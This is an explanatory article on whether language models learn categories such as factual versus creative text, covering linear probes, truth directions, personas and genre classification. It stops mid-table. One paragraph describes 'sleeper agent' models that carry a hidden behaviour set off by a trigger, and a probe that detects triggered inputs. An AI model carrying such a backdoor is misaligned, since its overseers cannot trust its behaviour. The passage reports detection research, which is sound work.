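# Whether neural networks learn categories such as "factual" and "creative" text, and how such categories can be detected

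## What "factual" and "creative" text mean, and what a probe measures

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its training material mixes encyclopedias, news reports and manuals with novels, fan fiction and jokes, and in ordinary training nobody labels which is which. Researchers ask whether the network forms categories such as "factual" and "creative" anyway. They mostly use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from the numbers a network computes while processing a text. The interpretation of a probe's score depends on exactly what the label stands for and what else could have produced the same score.

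The sentence "The harbour froze in January 1709, and for three weeks no ship could leave" could appear in an encyclopedia article on a port town or on the first page of a novel, and every word would have its ordinary meaning in both. In the encyclopedia it is a report, so a reader who finds that the harbour stayed open can demand a correction. The same demand would be misplaced for the novel, where the sentence sets a scene.

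The philosopher John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) compares a New York Times news item with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*. The reporter asserts what she writes, so she commits herself to its truth, has to believe it, and has to be able to give evidence for it. Murdoch pretends to make assertions, without any of these commitments and without intending to deceive. Searle concluded that a text is fiction because of the author's stance, not because of any property of its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) also holds that style doesn't make a text fiction, since some novels have footnotes and Truman Capote's non-fiction book *In Cold Blood* uses free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator slips into a character's own thoughts.

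Searle's point is about definition, and features of a text can still be evidence of its category. A text with footnotes, for example, is more likely to be non-fiction. A network that has processed billions of sentences can use such correlations without having anything like Searle's category. This is the main difficulty in interpreting what a probe finds.

### Five distinctions

People use "factual" and "creative" to describe at least five different properties, and a probe with a high score may be detecting any of them.

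A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as the news report, the recipe or the forum discussion. Registers differ in vocabulary, sentence length and layout. A genre is a conventional kind of text, such as science fiction or biography, and readers recognise it by its subject and plot as much as by its style. Register and genre can vary independently, so a science-fiction story can take the form of a news report. In machine-learning papers, "genre" often means what linguists call "register".

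Factual text is text that its author offers as a report of the real world, whether or not the content is correct. Creative text is text whose author is free to invent, and fiction is the main kind. According to the Living Handbook of Narratology, all human communities seem to separate serious discourse from playful pretence, even if some have no recognised practice of fiction. A single book can contain both kinds of text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle admitted novelists sometimes assert things in earnest, and gave the opening of *Anna Karenina* as a case. A dataset that labels whole novels as fiction therefore labels these assertions as fiction too.

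Truth, by contrast, is a property of a single statement and depends on the world, whatever the author's stance. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth category inside LLaMA-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. They considered only the truth of plain declarative sentences, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". Their definition excludes, for example, whether a model follows instructions. If a model is told to answer incorrectly and outputs that Paris is in Egypt, it has complied, but its sentence is still false.

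Recalling and inventing are processes in the model, and the finished text may not show which one produced it. Recall can produce creative text, since a model that outputs the first line of a famous novel may be reproducing a sentence that occurred many times in its training data. Invention can also occur in factual text, as when a model supports a medical answer with a journal article that does not exist.

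People probably run truth and stance together more often than any other two of the five. Examples, most of them from the philosophy of fiction, fill all four combinations:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual text** | A dictionary entry: the Spanish word "carne" means "meat" | A mistake in a physics textbook; the invented newspaper story "Jimmy's World" |
| **Creative text** | A scene in a historical novel that the author thought she had made up, and that really happened | "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective", taken as a claim about the real world |

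The example of the historical novel comes from the philosopher Gregory Currie, and it remains a novel however accurate it is. The newspaper story is harder to classify. Janet Cooke wrote "Jimmy's World" for the Washington Post in 1980 and won a Pulitzer Prize, which she returned after it came out that she had made up much of the story. The philosopher Harry Deutsch counts it as fiction masquerading as fact, because Cooke did everything an author of fiction would do. By the definition above, it is factual text with false content, because she offered it as a report. A probe that classifies the story as news is right on one view and wrong on the other, and improving the probe would not resolve the disagreement.

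The table also provides a quick check on an experiment. If all the factual examples are true and all the creative examples are false, a probe that responds only to truth and one that responds only to the author's stance will both score perfectly.

### From a text to a point

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model gives each token a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding context. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The numbers that come out of each layer are its activations.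 After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

The activations at any one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, as in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). Large models have thousands of columns. A simple classifier needs one vector per text, so the experimenter has to combine the rows, for example by averaging them. If a text of three tokens has the two-dimensional activations (2, 0), (4, 2) and (9, 1), its average is (5, 1). The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead scores each token separately and averages the scores. This gives the same result, because each score is a weighted sum of a token's activations, and averaging those sums is equivalent to applying the same weights to the average vector.

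Marks and Tegmark used only the activation at the full stop. They chose it after copying activations, position by position, from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the positions at the end of the sentence strongly affected whether the model went on to label the statement true. Using a single position suits a property of one sentence, but an average makes more sense for a category that is spread over a page.

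Before the first block, a token has the same vector wherever it occurs (ignoring any encoding of its position), so the average of a text's token vectors depends only on how often each token appears. A linear probe on this average therefore computes only a weighted sum of token frequencies. Later layers add context but don't necessarily erase this frequency information, so a probe on a much later layer may still rely on it.

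A network computes identical activations for identical input, so if it processes the harbour sentence on its own, no probe can detect whether an encyclopedist or a novelist wrote it. Any distinction the network makes between the two cases must come from the surrounding text, which in a model that predicts from left to right means the text that came before.

### Two ways to draw the line

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

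score = w · x + b

Here x is the vector for the text, w holds the weights, and b sets the threshold. If creative is the positive class, a score above zero means "creative" and one below zero means "factual". The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as closely as possible.

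The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting of this kind. The experimenter averages the vectors of the creative texts, averages those of the factual texts, and subtracts:

θ = μ(creative) − μ(factual)

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies this method to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and classifies a sentence by whether θ · x is above zero. A threshold of zero makes sense if the experimenter first subtracts the overall mean from the data, as Marks and Tegmark do. Otherwise the natural threshold is halfway between the two class means.

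Four invented texts with two-dimensional activations show how the methods can part ways:

| Text | Activations (x₁, x₂) | Difference of means: 4x₁ − 16 | Logistic regression: x₁ − x₂ − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative A | (7, 3) | 12 | 2 |
| Creative B | (5, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Factual C | (3, 3) | −4 | −2 |
| Factual D | (1, 1) | −12 | −2 |

The creative texts average (6, 2) and the factual texts average (2, 2), so θ is (4, 0) and the second coordinate does not affect θ · x. The halfway point is (4, 2), where θ · x equals 16, so the constant is −16.

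Logistic regression finds a different direction. Within each class the points lie along a diagonal, as they would if an unrelated property, such as text length, raised both coordinates together. Logistic regression cancels that variation by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Its direction tends towards (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the classes. With the weights in the table, creative texts get a probability of 0.88 and factual texts 0.12. Further fitting multiplies all the weights by a common factor and pushes the probabilities towards 1 and 0. A heavy penalty on large weights would pull the direction back towards (4, 0).

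Both probes classify all four texts correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. But they would disagree about a fifth text at (6, 5). Difference of means gives it a score of 8, which makes it creative, while logistic regression gives it −1, which makes it factual. Marks and Tegmark use a similar picture to argue that logistic regression can classify well and still miss the direction along which the network represents the category. Difference of means can also go wrong, because θ reflects every average difference between the classes, including length if the creative texts in the sample happen to be longer.

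### Scoring a probe on unbalanced data

If 90 out of 100 texts are factual and 10 are creative, a classifier that labels every text factual is right 90 per cent of the time, even though it can't tell the two kinds apart. Macro F1 is a score that reflects this failure. For each class, precision (P) is the share of texts given that label that belong to the class, and recall (R) is the share of texts in the class that are given that label. The F1 of a class is 2PR / (P + R), and macro F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores.

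The classifier that labels everything factual gets an F1 of 0.95 on factual texts and 0 on creative ones, so its macro F1 is 0.47. A better classifier correctly labels six of the ten creative texts but mislabels six factual texts as creative. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent, but its macro F1 is 0.74, with an F1 of 0.94 on factual texts and 0.55 on creative ones.

Comparing macro F1 scores across papers takes some care. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. The second averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5, although in the example here they agree to within 0.01. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that macro F1 also does not strictly treat all classes equally, because precision depends on how common a class is. If the better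 classifier were tested on 900 factual texts instead of 90, its macro F1 would drop from 0.74 to 0.56, even with the same error rates.

### Readable, learned, used

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer requires a comparison, and the right comparison depends on which of three increasingly strong claims is being made: that the category can be read from the network, that the network has learned it, or that the network uses it.

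A category is readable if a probe can predict it from the activations of texts that were not used to fit the probe. A good score directly supports this claim. A low score is weaker evidence that the category is unreadable, since the probe may only have been too simple. On the other hand, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a complex enough probe may compute the property itself from incidental features, or even from noise, which is a good reason to start with linear probes.

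For some purposes, such as raising an alarm about hidden behaviour, readability is enough, whatever the network does with the information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. The experimenters fitted a difference-of-means probe only to "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe ranked triggered inputs above untriggered ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

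The claim that the network has learned the category is harder to define, because the network receives only text, so any category it learns must depend on the wording. The claim means that the activations separate factual from creative text where word choice alone would not. At a minimum, an experimenter should therefore compare the probe with a classifier trained on word counts, and run controls that use a network with random weights or texts with shuffled labels.

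A probe's success can leave open which property it has found. Marks and Tegmark worried that their truth probes might be detecting probable text. In sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to the sentence. In the negated sentences the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country even after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverged, so probability cannot fully explain the truth probes' success. Marks and Tegmark say they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

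Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. An early layer may compute information that no later layer uses, and the probe will still find it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still predict it from the activations. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a source of hypotheses and ask for interventions to test them.

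Minimal pairs help show whether a network has learned a property that a probe can read. A minimal pair is two texts that differ, as nearly as language allows, only in the property being tested, so general differences in vocabulary cannot explain the probe's score. For example, Marks and Tegmark used "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada", which differ by one word, and only the second is true.

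Steering and ablation give evidence about whether a network uses a direction in its activations. In steering, the experimenter adds the direction to the activations while the network runs and checks whether the output shifts as predicted. When Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of false statements, the models moved towards labelling them true. In ablation, the experimenter removes the direction and checks whether a behaviour disappears. If it does, the network was probably relying on something the removal took away. Barez and colleagues caution that a behaviour may survive ablation because the network kept the same information in a second place.

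Steering results can also help in choosing between logistic regression and difference of means. Marks and Tegmark fitted both kinds of probe to statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish words, where their accuracy was very similar. They measured the effect of steering on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.58 for difference of means.

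One result in the same experiment is a reason to be careful about naming a direction after its effect. A difference-of-means direction between likely and unlikely text, computed without any truth labels, reached 0.70 in the smaller model, although the probe built on it was poor at judging truth overall. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability were strongly correlated (0.95) in the test statements, but they list the result as unresolved.

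## How predicting text can teach a network a category

Training adjusts a language model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. If information about the kind of document lowers the average loss, training can push the network towards representing that information, even though nobody supplies it.

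### What the kind of document is worth

Suppose that half the documents in a training set are fiction and half are factual, and consider only whether the next sentence contains dialogue. In fiction it does with probability 0.5, and in factual text with probability 0.1. A model that ignores the kind of document can do no better than predict dialogue at the average rate of 0.3. Its average loss per sentence is then

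−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.881 bits

A model with access to the category would predict a probability of 0.5 in fiction, for an average loss of 1 bit, and 0.1 in factual text, for an average loss of 0.469 bits. The average of the two losses is 0.735 bits, so using the category reduces the loss on this one prediction by about 0.147 bits per sentence.

The model has to infer the kind from the text, and Bayes' rule gives the best possible inference. After one sentence with dialogue,

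P(fiction | dialogue) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83

Dialogue is five times as likely in fiction as in factual text, so each dialogue sentence multiplies the odds of fiction by five, if the sentences are independent given the kind of text. A second such sentence raises the odds from 5:1 to 25:1, a probability of 0.96. If the first sentence had not been dialogue, the probability of fiction would have fallen to 0.36.

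These probabilities determine the prediction for the next sentence. After one dialogue sentence, the best estimate of the probability that the next is also dialogue is 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.43, and after two it is 0.48. It never exceeds 0.5, however much dialogue came before. Seeing a single sentence reduces the average loss on the next one by only 0.025 bits, about a sixth of the reduction that an explicit label at the top of the document would give from the start. The reduction grows as the text goes on. Knowing the kind of document also helps predict many other things, such as names, tenses and footnotes, so the network gains more from inferring it.

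Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that trained networks can carry running probabilities of this sort. They studied transformers, the design behind current language models, in which each position in a text can draw information from earlier positions through attention. They trained the networks on data from sources with hidden states, for which the theory of optimal prediction gives the probability that an ideal observer should assign to each state at every point. Although the networks were trained only to predict the next token, these probabilities could be read from their activations with a linear function.

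### The sentiment unit

The best-known early example of a network learning a category it wasn't trained to identify involves the sentiment of product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. The network was an LSTM, an older design that processes text in order and updates a fixed number of values, called units, at each step. It had 4,096 units, and its training objective used no sentiment labels.

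Radford and colleagues then fitted logistic-regression classifiers for sentiment to the final values of the units, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. One unit's contribution stood out. Its values on IMDB film reviews formed two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units.

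They also fixed the unit's value by hand while the network generated text. At +1 the network produced mostly positive reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 mostly negative ones. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network had isolated sentiment so cleanly. They guessed, by the same reasoning as in the dialogue example, that sentiment is such an important part of a review that knowing it helps the network predict the words. If so, which categories are worth learning depends on the training data, and they thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on romance and fantasy novels to encode the exact sentiment of a review. On a standard test of telling subjective from objective sentences, which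 is closer to the factual–creative distinction, their network had no noticeable advantage over other methods that learn without labels.

*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) found that removing the sentiment unit from the classifier's input barely changed accuracy, and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used the sentiment unit alone. Information about sentiment was therefore spread through the network, so finding one unit that tracks a category well is poor evidence that the network keeps the category in one place. The result from fixing the unit still stands, because it concerned the text that the network generated.

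*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* makes a weaker and better-supported claim about transformers. It reports that a direction in the activations, rather than a single unit, captures most of the information about sentiment, and that intervening on that direction changes the models' behavior.

### Learning to separate true from false

Sentiment has obvious verbal cues, but a false statement can use the same vocabulary as a true one, so it is harder to see why predicting text would teach a network to tell true from false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page has claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely than usual to be false too, so a model that registers the first falsehood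 can better predict the second.

They checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each mentioned event happened. Of the clear judgements, 2.09 per cent were negative, meaning that the event did not happen. Two mentions from the same article were both negative in 0.09 per cent of cases, about twice the 0.044 per cent expected if the judgements were independent. This support is rather indirect, because the labels record whether events happened, not whether sentences are true. For example, an accurate report that a minister did not resign mentions an event that did not happen.

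To isolate the effect, Ravfogel and colleagues built artificial data without verbal cues. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, capital of Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Whether the example is true is thus a hidden variable with two values, like the kind of document in the dialogue example. If there are many possible attributes, knowing its value saves

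H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits on the second attribute. That is 1 bit if half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

A network cannot find the hidden variable by counting words. The pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome are true, while France–Rome and Italy–Paris are false, but the two true pairs contain the same four words as the two false ones. If a classifier scores each pair by adding up fixed weights for its words, the scores of the two true pairs add up to the same total as those of the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it. The network has to compare the attribute with a fact it has already memorised.

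In the main experiment, a one-layer transformer with one attention head was trained on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ at 0.99. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and then predicted the correct second attribute with a probability near 1 even when the first pair was false. A linear probe began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to assign less probability to the correct attribute after a false pair, which lowered its loss on false sequences.

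Ravfogel and colleagues explained the separation in a simplified version of the network, where each token has its own coordinates and attention takes a plain average. For "France", the layer adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts the component for "France". For "Paris", it adds the component for "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris", so the contributions cancel in a true pair. In the pair France–Rome, four terms remain: a negative component for "France", a positive component for "Italy", a positive prediction of "Paris" and a negative prediction of "Rome".

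The remainders make the vector for a false pair longer, but a linear probe cannot yet detect this because the remainders point in a different direction for every pair. The next operation, normalisation, divides each vector by its length. Suppose all the coefficients in the layer equal 1. At the position of the attribute, a true pair leaves only the attribute's own vector and a marker for the position, each of length 1, so the squared length is 2. A false pair also leaves the four remainders, which averaging has halved, so the squared length is 2 + 4 × (1/2)² = 3. After normalisation, the position marker has the value 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in every true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in every false pair. A linear probe that uses only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, separates true pairs from false ones perfectly.

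The same operation helps the network predict the second attribute. A true sequence has a shorter vector, so the prediction makes up a larger share of the vector after normalisation. The network therefore gives a sharp prediction when the memorised fact is right and a flatter one when the attribute is random.

The lower loss does not explain the separation in every case. In the simplified network, the separation appeared even when every training sequence was true and knowing the hidden variable did not reduce the loss. In that case, it was a by-product of how the network stored facts. When attention was also trainable, the separation still appeared with 99.9 per cent true sequences. It did not appear with 100 per cent, apparently because the network learned to ignore the first pair.

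### From the small model to large ones

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained transformers of a more ordinary design, with two, five or nine layers, on short English sentences about a single type of fact, such as where a person works. They again grouped true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. The networks memorised the facts first, then developed a nearly perfect linear separation between true and false sentences in the last layer. Each network was trained on only one type of fact, so the experiment couldn't show whether a direction learned from sentences about workplaces would also separate true from false sentences about capitals.

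They then tested Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and ordinary training data, by having it complete sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and late layers. When they steered the model along the direction from the average activation for false sentences to the average for true ones, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

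They looked for the two phases in ordinary training using checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain its prediction was after false context than after true context, and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart. The probe's score is an AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen example of one class above a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

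| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap much more than in the small network, and the probe starts to improve well before the model has finished memorising. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because new facts keep appearing in a large model's training data. They also found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore learn the category for the same reason as the small network, but probably through a different mechanism.

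Some dependence on memorised facts seems to carry over. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a probe that could use all the activations of a small language model with one restricted to a single direction. The gap between the two probes widened as the share of facts that the model could not produce increased. In the artificial data, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that occurs most often with a subject. Marks and Tegmark similarly could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

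None of these experiments used fiction, so extending their results from falsehood to fiction is an inference. The condition that sentences of the same kind appear together probably holds even better for fiction, since a novel is nearly always still a novel on the next page. But unlike random errors, the invented sentences in a novel can fit together, even when there are thousands of them.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

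In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that models group the sources in their training data by shared features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They called such a group a persona. For example, the BBC and the New York Times might share a truthful persona. A model that infers the persona from the text so far could answer as that group typically would, even on a topic where it has little evidence about the particular source.

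If this is right, the activations should show whether an answer will be truthful before the model produces it. Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a chat model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the answer's truthfulness with a weighted F1 score of about 0.65 at the best layer, which is above chance but far from reliable. Since the model had not yet answered, they thought the probe was probably detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

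Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary quiz questions didn't help, so practice in answering questions can't explain the gain. They acknowledge, however, that the questions may share superficial patterns, such as "no" often being the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training lowered it to 31 per cent.

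In a more controlled test, the researchers trained small transformers on equations from artificial authors. Each operator had two meanings, one randomly chosen as the true one, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 for one author and 1 for another. In one dataset, two authors were mostly truthful about all operators and two were mostly untruthful. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators. Probes for truthfulness generalized better to new operators in the first dataset. In another experiment, the network answered truthfully for a truthful author on an operator it had never seen that author use, but only if the training data contained a consistent group of truthful authors.

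Because the "true" meaning was chosen at random, nothing in the equations made it more correct than the other, so the network must have learned which authors agree. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports a compatible result with real mathematics. Krestnikov trained networks on problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest network in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, compared with the 50 per cent expected from frequency alone. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 49 per cent. A different kind of false rule did lose probability, so consistency alone doesn't explain the results. Still, prediction seems to reward regularity more than truth. A category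 learned this way may be closer to "what this sort of source writes" than to "what is the case", and that may make it more useful for telling factual text from creative text.

Joshi and colleagues also rely on cues that the Ravfogel experiment leaves out. The artificial equations used by Joshi and colleagues explicitly identify the author, and their real questions differ in wording. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a network can learn to separate true from false without such cues if it has memorised the facts. A large model could learn in both ways.

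### One category or many local cues

A network could improve its predictions in all these examples without forming a category. In the dialogue example, it could count recent quotation marks and use the count directly to predict more of them. Its predictions would be identical to those of a network that computes the probability of fiction, and a probe for fiction would do well on both networks.

When many features of a text depend on its kind, a network needs far fewer links if it connects them through a shared category. With 20 such features, linking each one directly to every other would take 20 × 19 = 380 links, whereas a category needs only 20 links in and 20 out. A category also lets the network use one feature to predict another when the two have rarely occurred together. A network with limited capacity may therefore do better with a category, which is a reason to expect it to learn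 one but doesn't prove that it does.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some data, a next-token predictor need not pass a compact summary of everything relevant to the future to its final prediction step. Shai and colleagues found such summaries in the networks they trained, so the theorem describes a possible outcome rather than the usual one. A network that infers the hidden variable also does not necessarily predict better. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) altered transformers so that they had to extract the variable behind a set of examples. They did, but the later parts of the network had trouble using it for robust prediction.

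A transformer can encode some categories, such as topics, through relations between words. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) showed this by mathematical analysis and experiments. Words from the same topic get more similar vectors and higher attention weights between them than words from different topics. The transformer doesn't need a separate component for the topic as a whole.

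Networks can also use local cues and a shared category together. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to narrow patterns, such as "not hesitate" or a negative word after "not", and all write to the same sentiment direction. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke and Heindrich (2023) followed a neuron that detects German text. This neuron and a set of neurons that continue common German phrases formed separately, early in training. They later joined into one circuit, in which the phrase neurons activated only if the German neuron was active. A category that switches other predictions on and off in this way does more than a collection of separate cues. Networks may also learn word-level cues first, as *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found for moral language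 in a small model, though timing alone doesn't show whether a category is more than those cues.

Ravfogel and colleagues built artificial data in which individual words can't serve as cues to truth, and one coordinate separates all the pairs. Large models may not represent truth so simply. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes could separate true from false statements in early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic. This is hard to reconcile with the network computing a single truth signal once and applying it to everything.

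Both kinds of solution can also coexist in one network, and which has more influence can change during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family. They gave the models obviously true and obviously false claims as examples, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that relied on what sounds true would fail this test. The models' accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during training. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevails. They measured answers, so the activations could still have contained a truth direction when the answers followed a shallower cue.

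Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model about a hundred innocuous facts from the life of a historical figure and asked who it was. For Hitler, it gave the right name about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards. But on questions that required using that identity, such as the name of his doctor, its accuracy swung between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next. So the model could infer who the facts described long before it reliably used the answer.

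## Genre in word choice and in the activations of Mistral-7B

Fiction and non-fiction differ so much in vocabulary that a simple program can usually tell them apart without a language model. Anyone who claims that a network has learned the difference therefore has to show a result that word counts alone cannot achieve.

### What vocabulary gives away

Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, measured how well vocabulary identifies fiction. They sorted words into 40 supersenses, which are broad classes of meaning from the lexical database WordNet. For example, "smiled" and "laughed" are verbs of the body, and "eyes" and "hand" are nouns for the body. They represented each text, even a whole novel, by how often each of the 40 classes occurred. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified the texts. They trained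 it on four-fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every text was tested once.

| Fiction | Non-fiction | Texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction published since 2001 | Non-fiction narratives published since 2001 | 1,934 and 627 | 0.973 |
| First-person fiction | Memoirs | 1,025 and 229 | 0.964 |
| Third-person fiction | Biographies | 900 and 193 | 0.987 |
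| Fan fiction | Real-life stories from Reddit | 9,948 and 2,643 | 0.998 |
| Pages of fiction from HathiTrust, a digital library | Pages of non-fiction from HathiTrust | 2,500 and 2,500 | 0.886 |

The comparison with memoirs is especially useful because a memoir also tells a story in the first person, so neither the narrative form nor the word "I" can explain that result. However, the classes are unequal in size, which makes some of the scores look better than they are. If the F1 is the one for fiction, a classifier that labels everything fiction would get 0.86 on the first row and 0.90 on the memoirs. It would get only 0.67 on the HathiTrust pages, so the 0.886 there is a larger improvement than it seems, and the actual classifier had only one page to work with.

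In the contemporary books, the strongest signs of fiction were verbs of perception, nouns for the body and verbs of contact. In the HathiTrust pages, verbs of motion replaced verbs of contact. Fictional characters look, touch and walk more than the people in non-fiction do. A classifier trained on pages from 1825 to 1875 scored 0.903 on later pages, so this vocabulary has been fairly stable. A more flexible classifier needs only short passages. Piper and Zhou further trained BERT, an older language model, on passages from the contemporary books, and it reached an F1 of 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five-sentence passages.

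Piper and Zhou asked GPT-4 for 100 ordinary short stories, and for 100 more that used many historical dates, described social groups instead of individual characters, and left out people's bodies and appearance. A classifier trained on excerpts from the contemporary books labelled 67.5 per cent of the ordinary stories as fiction and none of the others. Both groups of stories were equally invented, so the classifier had learned the vocabulary of contemporary fiction and not whether the author was free to invent. When Piper and Zhou trained it on folk tales and contemporary non-fiction instead, it labelled practically all the stories in both groups as fiction. They concluded that GPT-4's idea of a story depends heavily on the folk tale. This result is hard to interpret, because the test contained no non-fiction by GPT-4, and a classifier that called everything by GPT-4 fiction would have done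 equally well.

### Reading kinds of text from Mistral-7B

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tried to identify kinds of text from the activations of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They call these kinds genres, although most are closer to registers. They used two collections of text, one generated by a language model and one taken from the web.

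The first collection began with 68 handwritten prompts, which grew to 669 with Mistral's help. Mistral answered each prompt with up to 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo then divided the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labeled each one. Human reviewers removed the chunks with wrong labels. This left 1,159 chunks of instructions, 699 of explanation, 548 of speech, 542 of narrative and 290 of code.

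The second collection was the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which contains texts from the open web with register labels. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged its many narrow categories into eight and gave each text a single label:

| Register | Texts |
|---|---|
| News report | 6,992 |
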